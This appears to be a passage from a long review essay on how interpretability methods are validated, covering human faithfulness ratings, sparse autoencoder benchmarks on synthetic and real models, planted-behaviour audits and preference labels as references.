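Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores miss by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Their measure is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that activates only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks. It was generally lower in random networks, where features didn't become more complex with depth. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, though, since the control with meaningless inputs had high entropy throughout.

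Simon and Zou saw the same pattern in their scrambled protein model, but the features for single amino acids got no credit because they were scored against Swiss-Prot concepts that curators had fixed beforehand. A language model that writes its own descriptions can label such a feature "glycine" and score well.

In the smallest Pythia models, however, the random versions did score lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found that such scores separated trained from random networks quite well. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained language models.

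### Beginners, experts and faithfulness

Other researchers ask people directly whether an explanation is faithful. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores statistics about a network's components and answers questions about them in plain language. One version covers a network that generates faces, and another covers a convolutional network (CNN) that sorts pictures into ten classes. In July 2026 they published ratings of both versions on a scale from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, the question was whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour.

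| Rating | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, face network | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Correctness, face network | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Faithfulness, picture classifier | 4.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 |

The people who knew least gave the highest marks. The experts may have given lower marks because they are more cautious about anything a language model writes, so their marks are not necessarily more accurate.

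The raters hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.008 for the faithfulness of the face explanations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts being consistently stricter, and point out that about 76% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. Neither argument is convincing. Raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, would be within one point of each other 82% of the time.

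The difference in strictness between beginners and experts also explains little of the disagreement. About 45% of the pairs differed by one point and 24% by at least two, so the average squared difference was at least 0.45 + 4 × 0.24, or about 1.4. The gap of 0.32 between the two groups adds only 0.32², or about 0.1, to that figure when a beginner is paired with an expert. Individual raters' own habits may also have contributed.

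Even perfect agreement would not have shown whether the explanations were faithful. Imagine two spam filters. One blocks messages containing the word "prize", and the other blocks messages from unknown senders. Both block a message from a stranger that begins "Claim your prize", and both come with the explanation "blocked because it mentions a prize". The explanation is faithful only to the first filter, but a rater sees the same message, decision and explanation in both cases, so has no basis for scoring them differently. The rater can judge plausibility, which is whether the explanation is clear and whether a sensible filter might work that way. To find out whether the explanation is faithful, someone has to delete the word "prize" and run the filter again.

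A language model that reads the same explanation is in the same position. Claude Opus rated the faithfulness of the face explanations 4.74 and GPT-5.1 rated it 3.94, while the human average was 4.03.

Chouman and colleagues have better evidence than the ratings, at least for the picture classifier. When they amplified the eight filters that their system linked most closely to a class, the network switched its answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Setting the linked filters to zero cut accuracy on the class by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random ones. They treat the ratings only as a check on whether the system's replies reflect the stored statistics, although they asked raters to judge more than that.

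### What only people can tell

Human judgement is still necessary. A printout of every weight in a network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no one could use it. Whether an explanation is clear, or short enough to act on, depends on its readers, so researchers have to ask or test them to find out.

Experts can also notice things that a formula can't measure. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues had three specialists use XALIGN, which shows several explanations of the same model side by side. The specialists found it useful for spotting influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the attributions. A formula would not have revealed that difficulty, though three specialists are a small sample.

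In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a classification of evaluations that researchers still use.

| Kind | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts use the explanation in real work | The XALIGN study comes closest |
| Human-grounded | People, often without special training, do a simplified task | Choosing the better of two explanations, or predicting a model's output |
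| Functionally grounded | No people take part, and a formal measure stands in for them | Randomisation tests, description scores |

The first kind costs the most and gives the most evidence about whether an explanation helps in practice. However, the classification doesn't separate good references from bad ones. Choosing the better explanation and predicting the model's output are both human-grounded tasks, but only the prediction task has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the participants' opinions.

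### Tasks with a checkable answer

Researchers can turn a question about explanations into a task that people can get wrong.

| Task | How researchers check the answer |
|---|---|
| Predict what the model will do with a new input | Run the model |
| Find the cause of an error | Compare it with a fault that they planted |
| Propose a fix | Apply it and test the model on new inputs |

*Pando* uses the first task, with a language model instead of people. Casper and colleagues used the second, asking people to identify a trojan's trigger.

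A good prediction task includes many inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Otherwise, a false explanation can seem to help people predict what a model will do. Suppose the spam filter blocks unknown senders, but people read the false explanation that it blocks messages about prizes. The two rules give the same decision on 90 of 100 test messages, so anyone who believes the explanation will predict those 90 correctly and the other ten incorrectly. If people without an explanation get 60 right, the false one appears to improve accuracy by 30 percentage points.

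*ConEx* (2026) showed 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted, such as a part of an object, and asked them to pick the matching explanation from five candidates. They could choose up to three, or none. The task has right and wrong answers, but the explanation method supplied the concepts, so a high score would show that people recognise the concepts, not that the network relies on them.

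In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), eighteen computer science students used a tool that explains a language model's components, rated its three pages for visual clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered questions about what they had seen. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Experience and score were not significantly related (correlation of 0.30, p = 0.23), but with so few students and nearly everyone close to full marks, the study had little chance of detecting a relationship.

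The students did rate the page with attribution heatmaps significantly lower than the other two (p = 0.006), and its median ease-of-use rating, 3 out of 5, was the lowest in the study, so the developers know which page to redesign. But a student can fully understand a false explanation, so neither the ratings nor the comprehension scores show whether the heatmaps are faithful.

People are also unreliable judges of how much an explanation has taught them. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two tools that teach beginners how transformers work. The two groups rated their understanding almost identically, but their measured accuracy differed. The 13-question test couldn't establish which tool taught more, though it ruled out a lead for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question. Fifteen participants each gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so their ratings did not show which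 topics they had failed to grasp.

### Testing a proposed fix

A fix is harder to get right by luck, because it has to describe what is wrong in enough detail to change the result. In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) have language models write such fixes for models that predict a number or a class from a table of data. The language models read the cases with the largest errors, guess what the original model is missing and write the correction as a formula.

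One task is to predict how much protein a mixture of chemicals will produce in a test tube. A linear model underestimated the yield when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both plentiful. For a mixture with 0.8 of NAD and 0.7 of spermidine, it predicted 0.58, but the true yield was 0.72. The first correction was 0.5 × NAD × spermidine, or 0.28. A second round added a term for folinic acid, which brought the correction to about 0.47. The system gave this formula a weight of 0.28, so the new prediction was 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.47, or 0.71.

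Over the whole dataset, the corrections raised the share of variance explained from 41% to 65%. When the same language model predicted yields directly, its predictions explained only 35%. The corrections also recovered the hidden structure in artificial data that the language model couldn't have seen in training, although Rezaei and Krishnan tested this with only two random seeds.

The 65% figure does not depend on whether a reader finds the explanation about NAD and spermidine convincing. It supports the formula as a correction, but other formulas might have reduced the errors about equally well. Rezaei and Krishnan therefore present their formulas as hypotheses that anyone can run and reject, and do not claim to have found the chemical mechanism.

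## Sparse autoencoders under different references

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against almost every kind of reference, with conflicting results. In *InterPLM*, SAE features matched many concepts in a protein database, but in *Pando*, SAE tools did not help an investigator find a planted rule. Since the method is the same, the results show how much the assessment of a method depends on the reference.

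### Activations made from a known list

Nobody knows which features an ordinary language model has, so nobody can count how many an SAE has found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features they chose.

Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, a random list of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the features are in superposition and their directions overlap. To make one activation, a program draws which features are active (34 on average), gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them up with a fixed offset b:

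a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

The program also imitates how concepts depend on one another. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together.

The SAE receives only the sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compare its features with the list. They measure the cosine similarity between each learned direction and its paired true direction, and use F1 to measure whether the learned feature is active at the right times.

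### A perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

Suppose the list has only two features, "animal" with direction (1, 0) and "dog" with direction (0, 1). An input about a cat has activation (1, 0). A dog is also an animal, so an input about a dog has activation (1, 1). An SAE might learn feature A with direction (1, 0) and feature B with direction (1, 1).

| Input | True features | Activation | Active SAE feature | Rebuilt activation |
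|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Animal | (1, 0) | A | (1, 0) |
| Dog | Animal and dog | (1, 1) | B | (1, 1) |

The SAE rebuilds every activation exactly, so its explained variance (the share of the activations' variation that it reproduces) is 100%. It also uses one feature for a dog where the true list uses two. SAE training rewards using few features, so it favours the SAE's list over the true one.

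Feature A has the right direction for "animal" but does not activate on dogs. If half the animals are dogs, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but this error would not affect a score based only on direction. Feature B activates on exactly the right inputs for "dog", so a score based only on when it activates would be perfect (its F1 is 1), even though its cosine similarity to the true direction is only 0.71.

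*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes the same problem in language models, where researchers call it feature absorption. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them but miss a seemingly arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on those words instead.

### How many features SAEs recover

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a smaller list of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and set it to use 20 per input. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to some SAE feature was above 0.8.

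The comparison covered four types of SAE. TopK keeps the same number of features active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first few features must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

| SAE type | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary |
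|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK's near-perfect score shows that the directions could be recovered from these data. The other three types failed to recover them, but their reconstruction scores showed little sign of this. These three explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally common. When frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

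The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so the percentages in the last column understate their usefulness for some purposes. Korznikov and colleagues spread the feature frequencies evenly on a log scale from about three in a million to 6%, a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction q of the features then accounts for roughly 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all feature activity, which is about 55% for the top 8% and almost 99% for the top 43%. TopK's dictionary would therefore cover nearly everything in a typical input but would be poor at finding a rare feature.

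In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs performed best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers reached 0.974, but they had the advantage of being trained on the true labels, which the SAEs were not. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

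Even a complete list of true features doesn't settle which type of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where Matryoshka had the lowest similarity to the true features and TopK the highest. They used their own training settings and a similarity score that lets several true features share one match, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. A claim that one type is better at "recovery of known features" is therefore incomplete without the score and training settings used.

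Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, much as the InterpBench and *Pando* teams do with theirs. SAEs assume that features are directions that add up. The benchmark satisfies this assumption by construction, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is fair for SAEs in general but weaker as a guide to choosing between them, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess both.

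### Random baselines in a real model

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. They made three restricted versions: one with the decoder fixed at random values, one with the encoder fixed at random values, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). If a score measures what an SAE has learned, the fully trained version should do much better than these three.

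Besides reconstruction and description scores, they used two other tests. In sparse probing, they pick the feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts, where guessing gets 0.5. In causal editing, they replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The table gives averages of three runs for BatchTopK SAEs.

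| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline did about as well as the trained SAE on all three scores in the table. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, which is a lot for only three runs each.

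The baseline that came closest on editing is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a direction starts at a random r and the model has a true feature f at right angles to r. The limit allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6f, whose cosine similarity to f is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. This SAE could learn a good deal about the model's features without breaking the limit. With the limit tightened to 0.95, which allows a similarity to f of at most 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

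The probing result is harder to dismiss, because a decoder with entirely random directions lost only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports their doubts about this test. It describes a dictionary taken directly from the weights that a model uses to turn its last activations into word predictions. Without any training of its own, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

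*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on synthetic data, SAE directions made a poor dictionary but a good starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. Starting from SAE directions, the slower method's similarity to the true features was 0.87 at the outset and 0.94 after five rounds. Starting from random directions, its similarity was initially 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. This advantage disappeared in much larger problems.

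### Whether one score predicts another

Researchers long judged a new type of SAE mainly by how well it rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether doing well on this predicts anything else by scoring more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on the traditional scores but best on five of the eight measures, at the usual numbers of active features. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better proxy scores don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

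Karvonen and colleagues call two of the five measures, sparse probing and feature absorption, diagnostic. A third is the Paris and Tokyo test. The other two are spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). In SCR, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, then remove the SAE features linked to gender to see whether the classifier's accuracy on professions improves. In TPP, removing the features for one class should harm the classifier for that class and no other.

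Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked such scores against known features. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, built a perfect SAE from the true directions, with every feature active at the right times. At its standard setting, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, possibly because the test removes ten features while the perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in one, so nine unrelated features are removed too. TPP's standard score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions (−0.03). On a real model, when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

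Sparse probing did much better, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87. But it barely distinguished between SAEs on the simplest tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although their similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its scores also vary between runs. When Chanin ran the single-feature version repeatedly on one real SAE, he found that differences below about 0.035 between two single runs could be chance. The gap between the trained SAE and the random decoder was 0.03.

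The general conclusion of *SAEBench* still holds after this audit, because the synthetic experiments also show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well and still have poor features. The ranking of Matryoshka first is less certain, because two of the five measures it is based on are unreliable.

### Using SAEs for a practical task

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's own activations, even with scarce or mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues tried to detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE. Prompting also beat SAEs at steering, which means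 making a model's replies include a chosen concept. These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

The result for detection isn't surprising. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack.

| Reference | What researchers measured | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
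| Known synthetic features | Share of 3,200 true directions recovered | 7–43% when frequencies vary | SAEs can rebuild activations well and still miss most rare features |
| Planted rules | Accuracy in predicting a *Pando* model's answers | 74.9% with SAE features, 75.0% without | These SAE tools don't help to find what a decision depends on |
| Biological annotations | Protein concepts matched in the best layer of *InterPLM* | 143 in the trained model, none after shuffling its weights | Some features reflect biology that the model learned |
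| Description scores | Accuracy in predicting from a description whether a feature is active | 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.88 for those kept near a random start | The descriptions fit the features, but this is not evidence of better features |
| Practical tasks | Detection of a named concept in 113 tasks | No better than using the activations directly | SAEs are not the best tool for detecting a concept that someone can already name |

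### Wrong references or different properties

All five results in the table could be true of the same SAE. A feature can match a binding site and have an accurate description even if the model doesn't use it in a particular decision. Wrong references therefore don't explain the disagreement, although SCR is clearly wrong, since a test that marks down correct features can't be measuring their quality.

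The other interpretation, that the references measure different properties, fits most of the evidence better. This can easily happen, as in the cat and dog example, where judging the same two features by timing and by direction led to opposite conclusions.

Researchers can often tell which reading applies by scoring a perfect answer and a random one. The test is wrong if the perfect answer scores badly, as with SCR. If the random answer scores well, the test may be measuring something real that doesn't require learning, so it can't support a claim about what the SAE learned. If a test passes both checks but its results still conflict with another test's, the two probably measure different things.

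Some disagreement between scores is noise. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, the rankings from different scores were nearly uncorrelated (0.08 on average). On many of the scores, retraining with another random seed changed which SAE ranked first.

The features also change with the seed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a method that learns more consistent dictionaries by working out the active features separately for each input. Consistency is useful because two different dictionaries can't both be the true list. But it can't replace a reference, because every run could learn the same wrong features, such as A and B in the cat and dog example.

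### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the tasks. SAEs did badly on tasks such as detection and steering, where someone names the concept in advance. They have done better when the task is to find the concept. For example, researchers have used them to find which themes make people click on a headline. Lindsey and colleagues, who use a close relative of SAEs, found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude before it began the line of verse that ended in that word, which suggested that it plans its rhymes. They confirmed this by changing the features.

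Peng and colleagues argue that errors do less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have used a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can label the headlines for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half of those headlines can still lead researchers to the right theme.

This is a good argument about false suggestions, which a later check can catch, but it doesn't cover concepts that the SAE never suggests. In the synthetic experiments, SAEs mostly missed the rare features, and a concept that nobody has thought of may well be rare.

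Tasks with named concepts can't test this position, because they don't require discovery. Biological annotations are only a partial test, since a feature gets credit only for what biologists already know. A planted behaviour is the best reference for discoveries about a model, because the researchers know the answer and the investigator doesn't. Existing results with planted behaviours give the position little support. SAEs didn't help in *Pando*, but its investigator only had to choose among ten named fields, so it didn't test open-ended discovery. In *AuditBench*, where the search was open-ended, SAEs helped little on average.

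These experiments still don't test Peng and colleagues' comparison between discovering a concept and acting on one. A direct test would plant one behaviour, name it to half of the investigators and ask them to detect it, and ask the other half to find it unaided. In each half, some investigators would use an SAE and others the best alternative. Suppose that 80% of those using the SAE succeed at detection, compared with 90% of those using the alternative. The position is then right for that behaviour if the SAE users do better at discovery, say by 50% to 40%, and wrong if they do worse there too, say by 30% to 50%.

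For discoveries about the world, such as what makes people click, the reference would be new data not used in the search. In the headline study, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives did, and people rated those hypotheses as more helpful. Movva led that study too, so a replication by another group would be worthwhile.

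## Is a mechanism an easier reference than a preference?

Kendiukhov, who ran the single-cell experiments, makes a strong claim: "Biology gives you the ground truth that language lacks." He argues that researchers can compare a circuit found in a model of cells with pathway databases and gene-silencing experiments, while there is often no outside reality that a circuit found in a language model ought to match.

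Kendiukhov compares biology with language in general, but human preferences look like the clearest case of what language lacks, since people disagree and often can't say why they chose. At its strongest, the argument that mechanisms make a better reference than preferences rests on five claims:

1. A mechanism is what it is, whoever judges it.
2. A question about a mechanism has one right answer.
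3. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by changing something and observing the result.
4. A known mechanism is a fact about the model.
5. A method that finds known mechanisms will also find unknown ones in other models.

### Records that an experiment can correct

Biological references seem to depend on human judgement, as preference labels do. Whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA doesn't depend on any biologist's opinion, but interpretability researchers score features against a database rather than the protein itself. People decide which proteins to study, how much evidence is enough and when to copy a label to a similar protein.

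An experiment can prove a curator wrong, for example about whether an amino acid belongs to an active site, but many preference labels have no comparable test. If an annotator chooses reply A on Monday and reply B on Friday, she may have misread one of them, or she may have changed her mind, in which case neither label is a mistake.

Preference labels meet one standard of independence, because annotators usually choose without seeing the output of the method under test. Biological records have the advantage that researchers can find and correct their errors. Planted circuits don't need curators, though researchers still have to check that the training worked.

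### One right answer at a chosen level

Even a simple mechanism has more than one correct description. For example, we can say that the heating came on because the room fell below 19 degrees, or because a metal strip in the thermostat bent and closed a switch. A method that reported the strip would score zero against a reference that listed only the temperature. Several circuits can also fit the same evidence at a single level of description, as the XOR networks showed.

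Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by choosing the level in advance. InterpBench scores whole attention heads, and at that level each of its models has one planted circuit.

The reason for a choice is harder to identify. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. She probably likes small classes and the liberal arts, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain her choice equally well. People immediately dismiss the alphabetical explanation because they know how students think. The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't include this knowledge, so it treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason.

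What we can learn from the labels also depends on which replies the annotators saw. If the two replies in every pair are equally formal, collecting more labels won't show whether people like formality. Movva and colleagues compare PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from a single model, which the developers asked for four replies with diverse values, so they differ more in topic.

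Researchers can fix these conditions too, by specifying the people, the prompts and the replies. Apart from ties, there is then one answer to which reply most of these people would choose, though there may still be several answers to why they would choose it. Mechanisms keep their advantage on the question of why, but only after someone has chosen the level of description.

### Whether "what people prefer" has an exact definition

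John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, sets a stricter standard. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he calls for the "True Names" of concepts, his term for mathematical definitions that still work when someone tries hard to exploit them.

His example is an electronic device that must not leak secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the secret and the leaked signal isn't enough. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is X². The correlation is zero, yet a signal of 0 reveals that X is 0. Requiring zero mutual information rules out every leak of this kind, so it expresses what the engineers wanted. To confirm that a definition is a True Name, Wentworth wants proof and experiments showing that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

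On this view, researchers can't properly score a method until they have defined exactly what it looks for. They have such a definition for a compiled program that counts x's, but not for gene regulation. A transcription factor may bind next to a gene without changing its expression, or change it only through other genes, and different databases and experiments count different cases as regulation.

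In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two independent coins, each flipped three times, might both land heads, heads, tails and appear linked. Wentworth replied that approximation is fine when the error is small everywhere. If a measure is always within ε of the true value, the option that scores highest on it is within 2ε of the best option. The danger is a measure that is accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong elsewhere. By this standard, a database with small errors throughout could still be a good reference. The rule "longer replies are better" is a worse reference because it can match nearly all ordinary pairs and fail on the unusual ones.

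Wentworth is cautious about whether human values have a True Name, adding "insofar as such a thing exists". He suggests an alternative, a "pointer", which is something that could generate the definition. For example, competition between manufacturers produces good nails even though nobody has defined a good nail mathematically.

Groups raise a further difficulty. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes an economics result implying that even an ideal market need not behave like one agent with a single set of preferences. A related problem can arise with just three annotators if they all value accuracy, brevity and warmth but each cares most about a different one.

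| Annotator | Cares most about | Ranking of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | A, B, C |
| 2 | Brevity | B, C, A |
| 3 | Warmth | C, A, B |

Two of the three annotators prefer reply A to reply B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best by giving all three the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each.

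*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a small set of preferences that holds across widely varying topics. This is compatible with the circle, since the three annotators agree on which considerations matter and differ only in how they rank them.

Something narrower can be defined exactly, such as the share of a given population that would choose reply A over reply B to a given prompt. Researchers can estimate that share by asking a sample of the population, and the share is enough to check whether an explanation predicts choices. Wentworth would not accept it as a target for training an AI, because people sometimes choose a reply that only looks good. Mechanisms, however, aren't always defined more exactly than preferences. Researchers have exact definitions for programs they wrote themselves, but mostly lack them for both gene regulation and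 human preferences.

### Changing something and looking again

Researchers can use interventions to study both mechanisms and preferences. They can patch a component they think matters and run the network again, or edit a reply and ask people again.

People can even comment on the proposed explanation. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants chose between two options and then saw what the system had inferred from the choice, such as a love of emotionally rich films. They could remove or correct each inference. One experiment used moral dilemmas and had 450 participants, and another used films and had 449. The researchers report that the corrections improved predictions of choices the system hadn't seen. The corrections must therefore contain information that the choices alone did not provide. We can't get such corrections from a network, although people's ability to make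 them doesn't prove that they know why they chose.

Interventions on networks still take much less work and are much better controlled than experiments on people. A researcher can run a network twice from the same state, whereas an annotator remembers the first version of a reply when she sees the second. Showing each version to different people avoids this but takes many more judgements. Suppose an edit raises the share of people who choose a reply from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 385 judgements of each version. With a reward model, they only need to score each version once.

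This difference tempts researchers to avoid collecting new human judgments. When He and colleagues use their explanations to correct a reward model, they add a superficial feature to the rejected reply and keep the original label. They filter the results to make sure the preferred reply is still better in substance. Keeping the label is reasonable for trivial features, but it no longer records a person's choice between those two texts.

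Lee and colleagues point out three problems with intervening on networks: changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can influence the same behaviour. Mechanisms are still easier to test by intervention than preferences are, but only because the experiments take fewer resources and are easier to control.

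### Facts about the model and facts about the world

A known mechanism describes how a model works if it is a circuit planted in that model, but not necessarily if it comes from biology. A binding site, for example, is a fact about a protein, and the single-cell experiments showed that an interpretation can match biology without describing how the model works.

| | Mechanism | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
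| About the model | Planted circuits and rules | Ratings of how faithful an explanation is |
| About the world | Protein annotations, gene-silencing experiments | Preference labels |

Preference labels are in the bottom row because they record facts about people, not about the reward model trained on them. Replacing them with biological records gives a reference based on mechanism instead of judgement, but it still doesn't describe what the model computes. Raters' answers about faithfulness do concern the model, but they are still opinions. Of these references, only planted circuits and rules concern the model and don't depend on anyone's opinion.

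### Whether success carries over

Most people who plant mechanisms or study proteins hope that the methods they validate will work on other models. They have some reason to expect this, since Geneformer, ESM-2 and today's chatbots are all transformers, and researchers apply the same sparse autoencoders and patching techniques to each.

But methods don't always carry over even within one model. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text, which failed to generalise to ordinary web text. The experiments on cakes, food and submarines found large differences between models that had learned the same quirk in different ways. Concepts also differ, since a binding site occupies particular amino acids and researchers can score a feature for it position by position, whereas sarcasm may depend on a whole conversation.

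A direct test would rank the same ten methods on planted circuits, protein annotations and a language model with a planted behaviour, then compare the three rankings. If the rankings agreed, success on proteins would be good evidence that a method is useful on language models. Without such agreement, the claim that success carries over from one setting to another is the weakest of the five. The claim is no stronger for preferences, because annotators in one dataset reward refusals that voters in another reject.

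The other claims hold best for planted mechanisms, because researchers chose the answer and therefore know it. They can also plant a preference, so this advantage is not specific to mechanisms.

### Writing the preference first

Suppose researchers decide that simulated annotators prefer whichever reply mentions a colour. They choose an odd rule on purpose, because a method that uses a language model could guess a rule the model already accepts without learning anything from the data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tested their method on rules that language models already accept, such as preferring polite answers, and on rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", which neither people nor language models generally favour or oppose.

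The researchers then collect 10,000 pairs in which exactly one reply mentions a colour. They label that reply as the winner, then reverse each label with 20% probability. About 8,000 labels still follow the rule, so someone who knows the rule will match only about 80% of them. The researchers should therefore score a method on whether it identifies the rule, not on how many labels it predicts correctly.

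Next, they train a reward model on the labels. As when four out of five annotators agree, the lowest loss comes from a reward difference of ln 4, or 1.39. The average loss on new pairs, labelled in the same way, is then

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for guessing. A loss well below 0.50 on the training pairs would mean that the model had memorised some of the reversed labels.

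The rule should have only two possible values. If the reply with more colours won instead, two colours would beat none in 80% of the labels, just as one colour would. But differences in Bradley-Terry rewards add up. If each extra colour added 1.39 to the reward, two colours would lead none by 2.77, which predicts a 94% win rate. No set of rewards could fit all the labels, so the researchers wouldn't know what a well-trained model should look like. For a graded rule, they could draw the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, which produces more errors on close pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differ from the error-free version.

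A reward model should be able to learn the colour rule despite the errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test, for a model trained on clean labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered this to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532. In a two-way choice, a random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels corresponds to about 25% wrong labels. The comparison is rough because that paper uses graded labels.

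But the researchers can't assume that the model has learned the rule. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features. The researchers therefore need to edit some new replies, for example by changing "a red mug" to "a large mug", which removes the colour but keeps the word count the same. If the model follows the rule, the reward should fall by about 1.39.

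### What the design can separate

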